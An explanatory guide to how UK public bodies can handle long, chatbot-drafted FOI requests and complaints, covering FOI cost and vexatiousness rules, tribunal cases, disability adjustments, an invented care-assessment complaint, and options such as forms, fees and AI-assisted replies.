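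An authority can use this rule only when it reasonably needs clarification to identify and find the information, not simply to delay its response. A very long request can still be clear. If the requester doesn't reply, the official code of practice suggests waiting two months before closing the request. If the reply doesn't help, the authority doesn't have to offer advice again, but it must still consider releasing any information it has identified.

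#### Would the information cost too much to find?

Section 12 lets an authority refuse a request if it estimates that the work would cost more than a fixed limit. The ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)* gives the limits as £600 for central government, legislative bodies and the armed forces, and £450 for all other authorities. Staff time counts at £25 an hour whatever its actual cost, so the limits are equivalent to 24 and 18 hours of work.

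An authority may count only the time spent checking whether it holds the information, locating it, retrieving it and extracting it from a document towards the section 12 cost limit. It can't count time spent deciding whether an exemption applies, blacking out exempt passages, or reading and making sense of the request. Section 12 therefore gives no relief from reading and interpreting requests, the work that chatbots have most clearly increased.

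The limit matters more when a chatbot has drafted too broad a request. Suppose someone wants to know how often a council misses care assessments, and the chatbot drafts a request for the outcome of every complaint on the subject in six years. If there are 300 files and each takes six minutes to check, the work would take 30 hours, or £750, and the council could refuse. A request for the last three years would take about 15 hours, or £375, and the council couldn't refuse it on cost.

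An authority has to make a real estimate, and tribunals check the arithmetic. In a case about trafficking victims' immigration applications, the Home Office claimed an hour for each of four database searches. The tribunal allowed half an hour, because the searches ran mostly unattended, and allowed nothing for presenting the results. The original estimate had only just exceeded the limit, so the refusal failed.

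#### Is the request vexatious or repeated?

Section 14 allows an authority to refuse a vexatious request, meaning one that places an unjustified burden on it, and some repeated requests. The ICO says authorities may consider using it when a request is "excessively burdensome" in ways the cost limit doesn't cover, or when people use AI in any of these ways:

- to send "repeated requests for substantially similar information"
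- to send requests "intended only to disrupt your work or impact your resources"
- to pursue matters that the authority has already told them it considers closed
- to send, as a group, a high volume of related requests as part of a campaign.

AI isn't what makes any of these requests vexatious. Officers could have refused the same requests if people had typed them by hand.

Two tribunal decisions from spring 2026 give a rough guide to what a public body may do with a submission that appears to be written by AI. Peter Swain, who works on health hazards in the offshore oil and gas industry, sent the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) a freedom of information (FOI) request with sixteen items. Some were accusations or hypothetical questions. Two others would have required staff to go through 2,036 cases, which the HSE estimated would take 716.6 hours, about forty times its limit. The HSE refused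 the request as vexatious, and the Information Commissioner agreed. The First-tier Tribunal disagreed in *Peter Swain v The Information Commissioner* (2026). It found that Swain's concerns appeared sincere and saw no evidence of harassment or of earlier FOI requests to the HSE. It concluded that the right ground for refusing the request was cost.

Steve Sanders sent the Financial Ombudsman Service 32 requests and between 800 and 900 emails after it dealt with his complaint about an insurer. The Information Commissioner found that many of the requests had little wider public value and that Sanders was using FOI law to reopen a decided complaint, according to the judgment on Open Court Data. The tribunal agreed that the requests were vexatious, as Solicitors Journal's *Sanders v Information Commissioner* (2026) reports.

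The choice of ground matters, even though Swain got no information either way. A cost refusal normally comes with advice on how to ask for less, and he can try again. An accusation of vexatiousness is also likely to start a quarrel. The Upper Tribunal has warned that unnecessary use of section 14 is "guaranteed to raise the temperature".

An authority can refuse a single request under section 14 solely because of its burden, but only if the burden is grossly oppressive and outweighs the value of the request. The ICO's *How do we deal with a single burdensome request?* quotes the Upper Tribunal's comparison between a request about alleged ministerial corruption and one about the number of paperclips in a minister's private office. It would take a far heavier burden to justify refusing the request about corruption. If burden is the only objection, the ICO also expects the authority to contact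 the requester before refusing.

Ignoring a request is risky, even if the authority considers it vexatious. In *Keith Kennaugh v The Information Commissioner* (2026), an authority had done this, and the Upper Tribunal judge held that its basic duties under the Act still applied unless the request really was vexatious. According to the ICO, to show that a request is vexatious, an authority may rely on what happened before the request and during the time limit for answering, but not on anything later.

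#### What help must the authority give?

Section 16 requires an authority to give advice and assistance, as far as is reasonable, to anyone who makes or plans to make a request. The ICO's *Section 16* lists three main situations that trigger this duty: the requester may not have given a real name, the request is ambiguous, or it would exceed the cost limit. So a caseworker may need to help at almost any of the steps above.

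A public body that refuses a request on cost needs to suggest how to narrow it, not just invite another. Sandwell council refused a request on cost and invited the requester to submit a new one "specifying exactly what information" he required, and the Commissioner ordered it to give him proper advice. *Under the microscope* (Wyeth, 2026) describes a recent case in which the authority gave good enough advice by suggesting a shorter period, a particular person or department, or specific types of document, such as formal reports. Each suggestion takes one sentence to write, and the requester can paste it back into the chatbot.

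Authorities can also advise people before they write. The ICO offers a short text for authorities to put on their websites, which gives much the same advice on checking an AI draft as its guidance for requesters. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) uses the website text almost unchanged.

### Complaints to councils

A council has more freedom with a complaint than with an FOI request, because the Code is guidance. But if the council departs from the Code without a good explanation, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman may find maladministration, meaning fault in how the council acted.

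#### Must the council answer every point?

The Code doesn't require a separate paragraph for each point, so an officer can address the points in groups. The council should also make clear which parts of the complaint it isn't responsible for. If one point is about a hospital, for example, the officer can answer it with a sentence naming the right organisation.

The officer should ask the complainant about anything unclear. At stage 2, the acknowledgement should set out what the council thinks is still in dispute and what outcome the complainant wants. It would be sensible to do the same at stage 1 for any long letter, so that the complainant can correct a wrong summary before the investigation. Unlike with an FOI request, asking a question doesn't restart the time limit for a response, though the council can extend it for a complex case.

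A council shouldn't hold a complaint back until the person sends a shorter version. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman tells councils not to add an "informal complaint" or "stage 0" before the formal process, and requiring a rewrite would come close to adding one. Schools aren't under the Ombudsman's Code, but Browne Jacobson similarly advises them to talk to the sender or ask for clarification, to make sure the sender understands the letter and its aims are clear.

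#### When does a complainant's conduct become unreasonable?

Councils often have a separate policy for complainants who take up far too much time or abuse staff. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Managing unreasonable actions by complainants* bases the test on whether the nature or frequency of someone's contact hinders the council's services or its handling of complaints. Examples include sending detailed correspondence every few days and expecting immediate answers, resubmitting a complaint with small changes, and pursuing the same issue with several organisations at once.

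A chatbot makes all of these behaviours easier, but the list doesn't include sending one long letter. The closest example is "Raising many detailed but unimportant questions, and insisting they are all answered". The word "insisting" makes this consistent with the duty to address every point. Someone who sends 25 points and accepts a reply organised around three issues has done nothing unreasonable. Their behaviour becomes unreasonable if they keep demanding 25 separate answers after the council has explained why it grouped the points.

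"Providing false information" is also on the list. A complainant who copies an invented case from a chatbot has done this, but probably believed the case was real. The ombudsman tells councils to consider the circumstances of each complainant, so the fair response is to point out the error. A complainant who keeps citing the case after that has less of an excuse.

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman recommends that a council normally give a difficult complainant an informal warning, then a formal one with examples of the conduct, and restrict contact only as a last resort. Serious cases may justify a restriction without warning. The council should give its reasons in writing and review the restriction at least every 12 months. It might limit the person to one named officer, or file further letters without replying. The Ombudsman still expects staff to check the filed letters for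 significant new information and for signs that someone is at risk.

### How do disability rights limit refusals and word limits?

The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which means taking reasonable steps to remove a substantial disadvantage. Northern Ireland has a similar duty under separate disability law. For example, a council's 500-word limit might disadvantage someone with a brain injury who can dictate their story to a chatbot but can't judge what to cut.

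The council could accept a longer letter from that person, take the complaint by phone, or have an officer write a summary for them to confirm. It doesn't have to agree to the adjustment the person prefers if another would work as well. Under the Code, it should record any adjustments it agrees and keep them under review.

Lawyers at the firm Sharpe Pritchard argue in Local Government Lawyer that word limits and declarations of AI use may be proportionate, but that public bodies should base such changes on clear policies. They also warn that a published complaints procedure can create a legitimate expectation, which means the law may hold a public body to what it has told people to expect. A word limit that an officer invents halfway through a case would therefore be hard to defend, even if the complainant isn't disabled.

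Disability can also explain behaviour that looks unreasonable. Someone who sends five emails in a day may have trouble organising information, and one weekly phone call might work better than a warning. The ombudsman tells councils to check for this before giving a formal warning. But the duty doesn't oblige a public body to answer everything. Sanders is autistic, and the tribunal still found his requests vexatious.

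FOI officers have to think about this too. If someone can't write an FOI request because of a disability, the ICO suggests that the authority take it down by phone and send it to them to confirm. The 20 working days for responding start when the person confirms it.

### A 20-page complaint about a missed care assessment

In this invented case, Ms Reid, who has multiple sclerosis, asked an English council to assess her need for care. The council arranged a visit for 14 July 2026, but nobody came. On Monday 5 October, the council received a 20-page complaint from her, with 22 numbered points and several signs that a chatbot wrote it.

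The officer first checks which procedure applies. The complaint is about adult social care, so regulations made in 2009 apply instead of the Code. *Complaint Handling Guides Launched* describes the ombudsman's separate guide for these complaints, which follows the standards for NHS complaints. The officer then reads all 20 pages of the complaint and sorts its points.

| Subject | Number of points | What the officer does |
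|---|---|---|
| The missed visit, and no new date since | 9 | Investigates as issue 1 |
| Unreturned calls on 15 July and 3 August | 4 | Investigates as issue 2 |
| £660 spent on help with washing | 3 | Investigates as issue 3 |
| Legal claims | 4 | Answers in one short paragraph |
| A demand to dismiss the social worker | 1 | Explains that the complaints procedure can't decide this |
| Figures for the assessment waiting list | 1 | Passes to the FOI team, with an answer due by 2 November |

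Two other details matter more than most of the numbered points. On page 9, Ms Reid says she has fallen twice while washing, so the officer alerts the social care team the same day. On page 14, she says long letters and phone calls exhaust her and asks for short emails. This is a request for a reasonable adjustment, and the officer records it.

The officer then sends her an email of about 150 words, which starts by saying that a social worker will contact her about the falls and a new assessment date. The officer lists the three issues, asks whether anything important is missing, and requests receipts for the £660. The email ends with the investigating officer's name and the date by which the FOI team will reply. The officer doesn't mention AI, because it makes no difference to what the council needs to know. While waiting for her reply, the officer checks the social worker's diary for 14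 July.

A less careful officer might have seen the headings and an untraceable court case, and replied that the council doesn't accept AI-generated complaints. That reply would have left the missed visit unaddressed and ignored an FOI request, a request for an adjustment and a warning that someone was getting hurt. It would be almost as bad to dismiss all four legal claims because one relies on an invented case. One of the others is correct, since the Care Act 2014 requires councils to assess adults who appear to need care.

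The officer could make a subtler mistake by choosing the three issues without showing them to Ms Reid, who may care most about something that takes up only one line. An AI summary might omit that line, or the falls on page 9, so it can't replace reading the letter. The ICO reminds authorities that FOI law covers what staff generate with AI at work, including their prompts. An officer who asks a chatbot to "find reasons to reject this" may later have to disclose the prompt.

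Ms Reid made mistakes too. She put the most urgent fact on page 9, didn't check the court case, and asked for a dismissal, which wasn't possible under the procedure. Any of these could have delayed her assessment if the officer had been busier. But none of them affects whether the council failed to visit her.

### The guidelines from Western Australia

In August 2026, Ombudsman Western Australia issued two pages of guidelines on AI-drafted complaints. They have no legal force in the UK, but they address the same issue and start from the same principle, which is that it doesn't matter whether someone used AI as long as the agency can understand the problem.

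The Australian ombudsman's guidance is more practical than the British guidance in one respect, because it suggests that agencies give complainants a prompt to paste into a chatbot. The ICO's website text lists what people should check in a draft. The Australian prompt is for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice, with gaps for what happened and what they want. A British council could put something similar above its complaint form at almost no cost, and it might prevent some 20-page letters.

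The ombudsman's suggested reply to an unclear complaint needs more care. It tells the person that they may have used AI, that this has made the complaint hard to understand, and that they should explain it in their own words. If the officer has guessed wrong, someone who spent a weekend writing the letter will be insulted. Ms Reid did use a chatbot, but because writing exhausts her, so asking her to use her own words would take away the help she relied on. Asking her to confirm a list of three issues would get the same information with much less effort from her.

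When someone uses AI to challenge a decision, the Australian agencies may reply that the person's response appears to be AI-generated and may have misinterpreted what the agency told them. The ICO also lets officers point out when AI has got something wrong. But suspecting that AI wrote an argument doesn't answer it, so the officer still has to tell the person which statement is wrong and why.

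## Should public bodies restrict submissions or expand their capacity?

Most public bodies would do better to make complaints easier to read than to restrict submissions. A good form, with the telephone as an alternative, can shorten complaints without excluding anyone, but it won't reduce the number of complaints. A body can do that only by deterring people or giving them less to complain about, and if it does neither, it needs more capacity.

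Schmitz and colleagues describe these options in their study of agentic flooding. A government can suppress demand by adding friction, making submissions harder or more expensive to send. It can also reduce what people stand to gain, for example by narrowing eligibility or fining unsuccessful applicants. Alternatively, it can increase capacity by hiring staff, redesigning the service or using AI to process requests.

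Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the study's 84 cases, usually in a small way. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, added friction in 14 and changed the design of the service in 13. Governments can add friction almost at once, but it falls hardest on people who are poor or less confident online. Redesigning the service avoids that problem, but large projects can take years or decades. The researchers think governments may fall back on friction when submissions surge because nothing else is ready in time.

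Their evidence that friction works comes from earlier surges, since they didn't measure whether any response to AI had succeeded. They also say friction may not make submissions shorter, which is true of a fee but not of a word limit.

### What each restriction would do

The table applies to England. The entries on speed are rough estimates.

| Restriction | Fewer submissions? | Shorter ones? | Who it mainly deters | How soon | Law needed |
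|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | Hardly | Yes | People who find it hard to cut a letter | Weeks | A clear policy for council complaints; new law for FOI |
| Form as the only route | Somewhat | Yes | People who are offline or unsure online | Weeks or months | New law for FOI and adult social care |
| Identity check | Somewhat, mainly automated ones | No | People without documents or afraid of reprisals | Months or years | New law for FOI |
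| Limit per person | Yes, from frequent senders | No | People with several real problems | Weeks, if the body can identify senders | New law for FOI; hard to reconcile with the councils' Code |
| Fee | Yes | No | People on low incomes | Months or longer | New regulations or an Act |
| Required informal stage | Fewer formal complaints | No | People afraid to confront staff | Months | New rules for schools; the councils' Code advises against it |
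| Statutory definition of "vexatious" | A few | Hardly | Persistent complainants, some of them right | A year or more | An Act |

#### Word limits and forms

Some UK bodies have begun to cap the word count of complaints or require a fixed template, according to 凤凰网, which doesn't name them.

Dorset Council has gone further than most. Bevins reports in *AI complaints ‘overwhelming’* that its audit and governance committee backed a plan to accept complaints only on an online form and no longer by email. The council received 2,400 complaints in 2025–26, up from under 800 five years earlier, and one officer spends all their time entering them into its system. The form would remove this retyping even if complaints stayed as long as before.

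Tony Bygrave, the complaints manager, told councillors that people who couldn't use the form could still complain in other ways, including by phone. Councillor Andy Todd was still uncomfortable and wanted the council to support the complaints team instead. The committee asked for a report after six months. If complaints have fallen by then, the council will need to find out whether people had fewer problems or gave up on complaining, so it should compare the number of phone complaints before and after the change.

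The council also wants to reduce each complaint to what it considers the key points and answer only those. That is riskier than the form, because under the ombudsman's Code the council should address every point. Letting the resident correct the list of key points before the council replies would be safer.

Dorset can't apply the rule to everything. The regulations on adult social care complaints let people complain orally, in writing or electronically, so a council that refused an emailed complaint about a care assessment would probably be breaking them. An FOI request sent by email is also valid, however long it is.

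#### Identity checks and limits per person

A limit on how many requests one person can make is easy to evade under a false name. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity systems partly because they let a computer enforce such a limit. The same system can fill in details the government already holds, which makes applying easier for honest users. Denmark, Estonia, Singapore and South Korea have mandatory systems. Weaker checks are becoming less useful because software can now pass many of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots.

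An identity check on complaints would currently do little to help UK bodies, because the long letters they report come from real residents. It could also put off patients and care users who already fear that complaining will affect their service.

A limit per person could also block justified complaints. The parent of a disabled child, for example, may have separate disputes about school transport, respite care and housing. FOI law has a fairer version, which lets an authority add together the cost of similar requests that one person makes within 60 working days. This stops people from avoiding the cost limit by splitting one huge request into ten, without restricting those who ask about ten different things.

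#### Fees

In 2025 the Australian government considered bringing back fees for FOI requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. Opposition and crossbench politicians called the plan "undemocratic". The study by Schmitz and colleagues is unclear about whether the fees returned, describing them as under consideration in some places and as reintroduced in another. It also describes such measures as apparently effective but gives no figures for requests after a fee, so the Australian case can't show that fees work.

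Britain's employment tribunal fees provide better evidence about the effects of restricting submissions. From 2013, workers had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim to a hearing, and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled the fees unlawful because they prevented access to justice. The court noted that a smaller share of claims had succeeded since the fees began, so the fees hadn't filtered out weak claims.

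A fee should discourage people who expect to lose, but it also discourages people whose claims are small. If a complaint costs £20, nobody will complain to recover £15, even if they are certain to win. Many complaints to councils are worth little or no money, so even a low fee could stop many good ones.

Public bodies could charge a narrower fee, only to businesses that complain for profit. The Financial Ombudsman Service has charged claims management companies and other professional representatives since April 2025, while consumers still complain for free. The Netherlands instead stopped such businesses from collecting fees on certain requests. Neither measure affects someone who uses a chatbot for their own complaint.

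#### The schools white paper

The Department for Education's schools white paper, published in February 2026, avoids most of these restrictions. According to Browne Jacobson, it promises clearer guidance for schools on vexatious complaints, updated guidance for parents, and new mutual expectations with timeframes for resolving disputes. In the firm's survey of school leaders, 68% agreed that the guidance on vexatious complaints was needed, while 47% and 45% supported the other two proposals.

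The most popular further measure among school leaders was a statutory definition of vexatious complaints, which 72% wanted, while 58% wanted a rule to stop parents from skipping the informal stage and 43% wanted statutory home-school agreements.

A definition of "vexatious" would help a headteacher who has given a final answer and keeps receiving the same complaint. It would do little about a parent's first letter, even one of 45 pages, since a single letter is rarely vexatious. Nor would it end arguments about the word. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't define "vexatious", so tribunals had to work out the meaning case by case. They would have to interpret a definition too, and a parent could easily use a chatbot to write ten pages arguing that it doesn't apply.

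The informal stage is more promising, because a conversation can settle a dispute before anyone has written anything. Academies in England must already offer an informal stage, but parents can try to skip it and make a formal complaint. A rule against skipping it would need exceptions, such as when the complaint is about the person the parent would have to talk to. The rule might also fail if staff handle the conversation badly. More than half of the leaders said that fewer than 10% of their staff had received suitable training in difficult conversations or complaints in the past year. Schools can provide that training without new legislation.

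#### Advice to people who use chatbots

Public bodies can also try to improve the drafts. Hertfordshire County Council's *Using AI when you contact the council* gives residents sample prompts and advises them not to ask chatbots for laws or formal legal language. It also tells them to use placeholders such as "my relative" instead of personal details. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman also suggests prompts on its website.

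Advice costs almost nothing, needs no new law and deters nobody from complaining. But people see it only if they visit the right page before writing, and someone who has just had a complaint rejected may go straight to a chatbot. Paula Sussex, the ombudsman, expected the prompts to "take us so far".

### One complaint, with a word limit and on a form

Ms Reid's 20-page complaint from the previous section is a useful test of whether public bodies should make complaints harder to submit or redesign how they handle them. A council visitor missed her care assessment, and she has fallen twice while washing, which she mentions on page 9.

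Suppose the council asks for no more than 1,000 words. The complainant pastes her letter into a chatbot and has a shorter version within a minute. Without information about what the council needs, however, the chatbot might keep the missed visit, the £660 she spent on help and two of her legal claims, but cut any mention of the falls.

Now suppose the council offers a form with these questions:

- Is anyone in danger now?
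- What happened, and when?
- What harm or cost has it caused?
- What would you like the council to do?
- Do you need any changes to how we contact you?

The officer now reads about the falls first. The form has a separate link for FOI requests, so the question about waiting lists goes to the right team. It also explains that the complaints procedure can't be used to dismiss a social worker. It has no box for legal claims, but leaving them out does no harm because the council should know its own duties.

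The times below are invented. They are based on the reading speed and the ten minutes per legal reference from the earlier worked example, and do not include any later rebuttal.

| Step | 20-page letter (minutes) | 1,000 words (minutes) | Form with 500 words (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it | 50 | 5 | 3 |
| Find the grievance | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Check the law | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Ask for missing details | 20 | 20 | 5 |
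| Investigate | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Reply | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| **Total** | **460** | **365** | **308** |

The word limit saves 95 minutes, more than half of the 152 that the form saves. Its main weakness is that, although it is meant to control chatbots, it is hardest on people who don't use them. Ms Reid needs a minute to shorten her complaint, but a man who has written 1,500 words by hand about the same problem may need an hour to remove a third of them, and he may give up. The form shows him what to write, and if he is offline, an officer can ask him the same questions by phone.

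This supports the study's claim that friction is less fair than redesign, but the trade-off between fairness and speed is weaker. A council can put a five-question form on its website in weeks. The projects that take years involve identity systems or shared records, and all the redesigns the study found in response to AI were small. The same form also counts as redesign if people can still write or phone, but as friction if the council refuses everything else.

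A form also has drawbacks. Someone who has had two years of small problems with a care home may not be able to fit them into a box marked "What happened, and when?", so the form needs room for a timeline. A form also makes complaining easier, which could increase the number of complaints, and it saves little time on the many that are already short.

### Ways to add capacity

#### More staff and stricter triage

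Extra caseworkers can deal with both short and long complaints, and hiring them doesn't deter anyone from complaining. But it takes money and time, and each new caseworker at the health ombudsman's office needs ten months of training. The office's chief executive, Rebecca Hilsenrath, told MPs in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the office was also expanding its legal team to deal with long AI-drafted challenges.

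The office rations investigations using severity scores, which also take account of barriers to justice and wider public concern. This helps the most serious cases move faster, but it doesn't add capacity. In the study's terms, rationing reduces the expected benefit of complaining, because fewer people get an investigation.

If the office publishes its scoring criteria, complainants can use a chatbot to present an ordinary delay as a systemic failure. Hilsenrath said the office had at first held back a fuller explanation partly because complainants use AI and it wanted a fair result. It then decided to be open. That seems right, because people should know why an ombudsman has turned them away, but caseworkers will have to score the facts of each complaint, not its wording.

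#### Portals

The office was testing two portals in March 2026. One will let complainants follow their case, and the other will ask organisations for evidence that they have carried out the office's recommendations. The first can save staff from answering questions about a case's progress, but it can't shorten the investigation. The office said it would keep its phone lines open and have a person answer every call.

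#### Better first decisions

A public body that makes fewer mistakes gets fewer justified complaints, however people write them. If it also explains its decisions well, it may get fewer unjustified complaints. A restriction can reduce both kinds of complaint only by deterring some people who have a good case.

The health ombudsman promotes this through complaint standards for the NHS and government. The NHS standards aren't mandatory, and the office hadn't asked how many trusts had adopted them. Over 400 people in government and 900 in the NHS took its free training in a year, which is few for organisations of that size. The office is considering whether to give lower priority to complaints that a trust has already handled properly. This would give trusts a reason to improve, although a trust can handle a complaint politely and still reach the wrong answer.

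Hilsenrath also wants to copy the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's practice of looking at similar complaints about one council together, so that one investigation can cover most of the work on them.

The office wants a 10% gain in efficiency from digital tools, which would remove about two-thirds of its forecast shortfall for 2026–27 if the forecasts didn't already include it. At the rate it was growing, demand would cancel out that gain within a few months.

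### Can public bodies use AI to answer the letters?

Eichler reported in September that Wiltshire Council already uses AI for some administration so that officers can concentrate on investigating. The council plans to produce guidance on responsible use in 2026–27 and says human judgement will remain central. In *Wiltshire Council on rising complaints and the use of AI*, Eichler (2026) then interviewed the council's legal director, Perry Holmes, about what the tools had enabled staff to do. According to 凤凰网, the council is also considering using AI to summarise long emails and draft first replies.

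Summaries would shorten only the reading, and in the earlier worked example checking the law takes nearly twice as long. A tool that looked up each legal reference in an official database would therefore be more useful, and it wouldn't need to interpret the complaint. South Korea has introduced a similar service that checks whether court case numbers are genuine.

MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes government pilots in which councils used AI to analyse responses to planning consultations, and the results suggest similar caution. The headline savings covered only part of the work. Removing personal details, formatting the data and repeating the analysis took some councils two to three weeks, and planning officers still had to check the results. Complaints arrive one at a time, so a council can't spread that preparation over thousands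 of them as it can with consultation responses.

#### The local government ombudsman's assistant

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has given its online assistant a task where mistakes matter less. The assistant, announced in January 2026 in *Introducing the new virtual assistant*, explains how to complain and what the ombudsman can look at. One aim is to reduce premature complaints, which people make before the council has had a chance to answer.

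The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's chatbot handles between 1,000 and 2,000 interactions a month, according to its official record, *LGSCO Chatbot*. It runs on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026. It answers from the ombudsman's website and other approved documents, and should reply "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. Staff monitor it daily. People can still complain by phone, in writing or online, and the chatbot can't stop anyone from complaining.

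The ombudsman received about 2,300 complaints a month in 2025–26, so an assistant used this often could make a noticeable difference by sending even a tenth of its users to the right place. The record lists fewer premature complaints as a measure of success but gives no results.

#### Errors

The "I don't know" rule should reduce hallucinations. According to the record, it prevents them, but a model can still misread an approved page or choose the wrong one. General chatbots are less restricted. The Open Data Institute tested them with more than 22,000 prompts about public services and found they couldn't give reliable information, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

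A summary tool can make a more dangerous mistake by leaving something out. DG Cities' *Council complaints* describes an early prototype that summarised complaints to a council and labelled their urgency. Its unreliable summaries and labels were among the main barriers to using it in practice. Newer models are much better, but even a low error rate matters. If a council gets 13 long letters a month and its tool omits an urgent fact from one summary in 50, that will happen to about three letters a year.

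Before relying on the tool, a council could test it on 200 old complaints and compare its summaries with what officers found when they read the letters.

#### Confidentiality

Complaints often contain medical details, debts and accusations against named people. An officer who pastes one into a public chatbot may disclose all of that without the complainant's knowledge. East Sussex County Council was evaluating Microsoft's Copilot as an alternative. The council's *Microsoft Copilot 365 (Copilot)* says that the council stores the data it uses with Copilot in its own secure Microsoft system, and that Copilot won't make decisions about residents.

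The ombudsman's assistant avoids much of the risk by not asking for personal details. If people type them anyway, only four account holders at the ombudsman can normally see the chat, and the system deletes it after a month. That approach suits general questions, but a tool that drafts replies has to process the complaint. The council therefore needs a contract that controls where the data goes and whether the supplier can train models on it.

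#### Automated decisions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's rules on significant decisions made by computers without meaningful human involvement. A public body must still tell people about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data, which many complaints about care include.

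Public bodies have mostly promised to keep people in charge when they use AI. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *AI Strategy*, dated April 2025, says AI "will not make our decisions". It also says the ombudsman wants to be able to hold councils to account for the AI they rely on. Bath and North East Somerset Council uses AI to draft some letters and reports, but its *Use AI technologies* says a qualified officer always reviews, edits and approves the final version.

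The value of these promises depends on how carefully officers review the AI's decisions. An officer who approves sixty AI-written rejections in an hour hasn't really decided any of them. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum seriously questions whether automated decisions would be accurate and whether the public would accept them. Complainants have particular reason to object, because many are complaining that nobody listened to them.

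#### When AI answers AI

凤凰网 reports that people in the sector expect public bodies may end up using AI to screen AI-generated letters, with humans still checking facts and making the final decisions. This could save time on each letter but increase the total work. Suppose a drafting tool cuts the time an officer takes to answer a rebuttal from 40 minutes to 15. If the quicker replies are vaguer and residents send three rebuttals instead of one, the officer spends 45 minutes.

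The two-stage complaints procedure limits this exchange. The council should use AI to make its replies more specific rather than longer, because a longer reply gives the resident's chatbot more to answer. A two-paragraph reply that includes the social worker's diary entry for 14 July would resolve more of the complaint than four pages of general assurances that the council takes complaints seriously.
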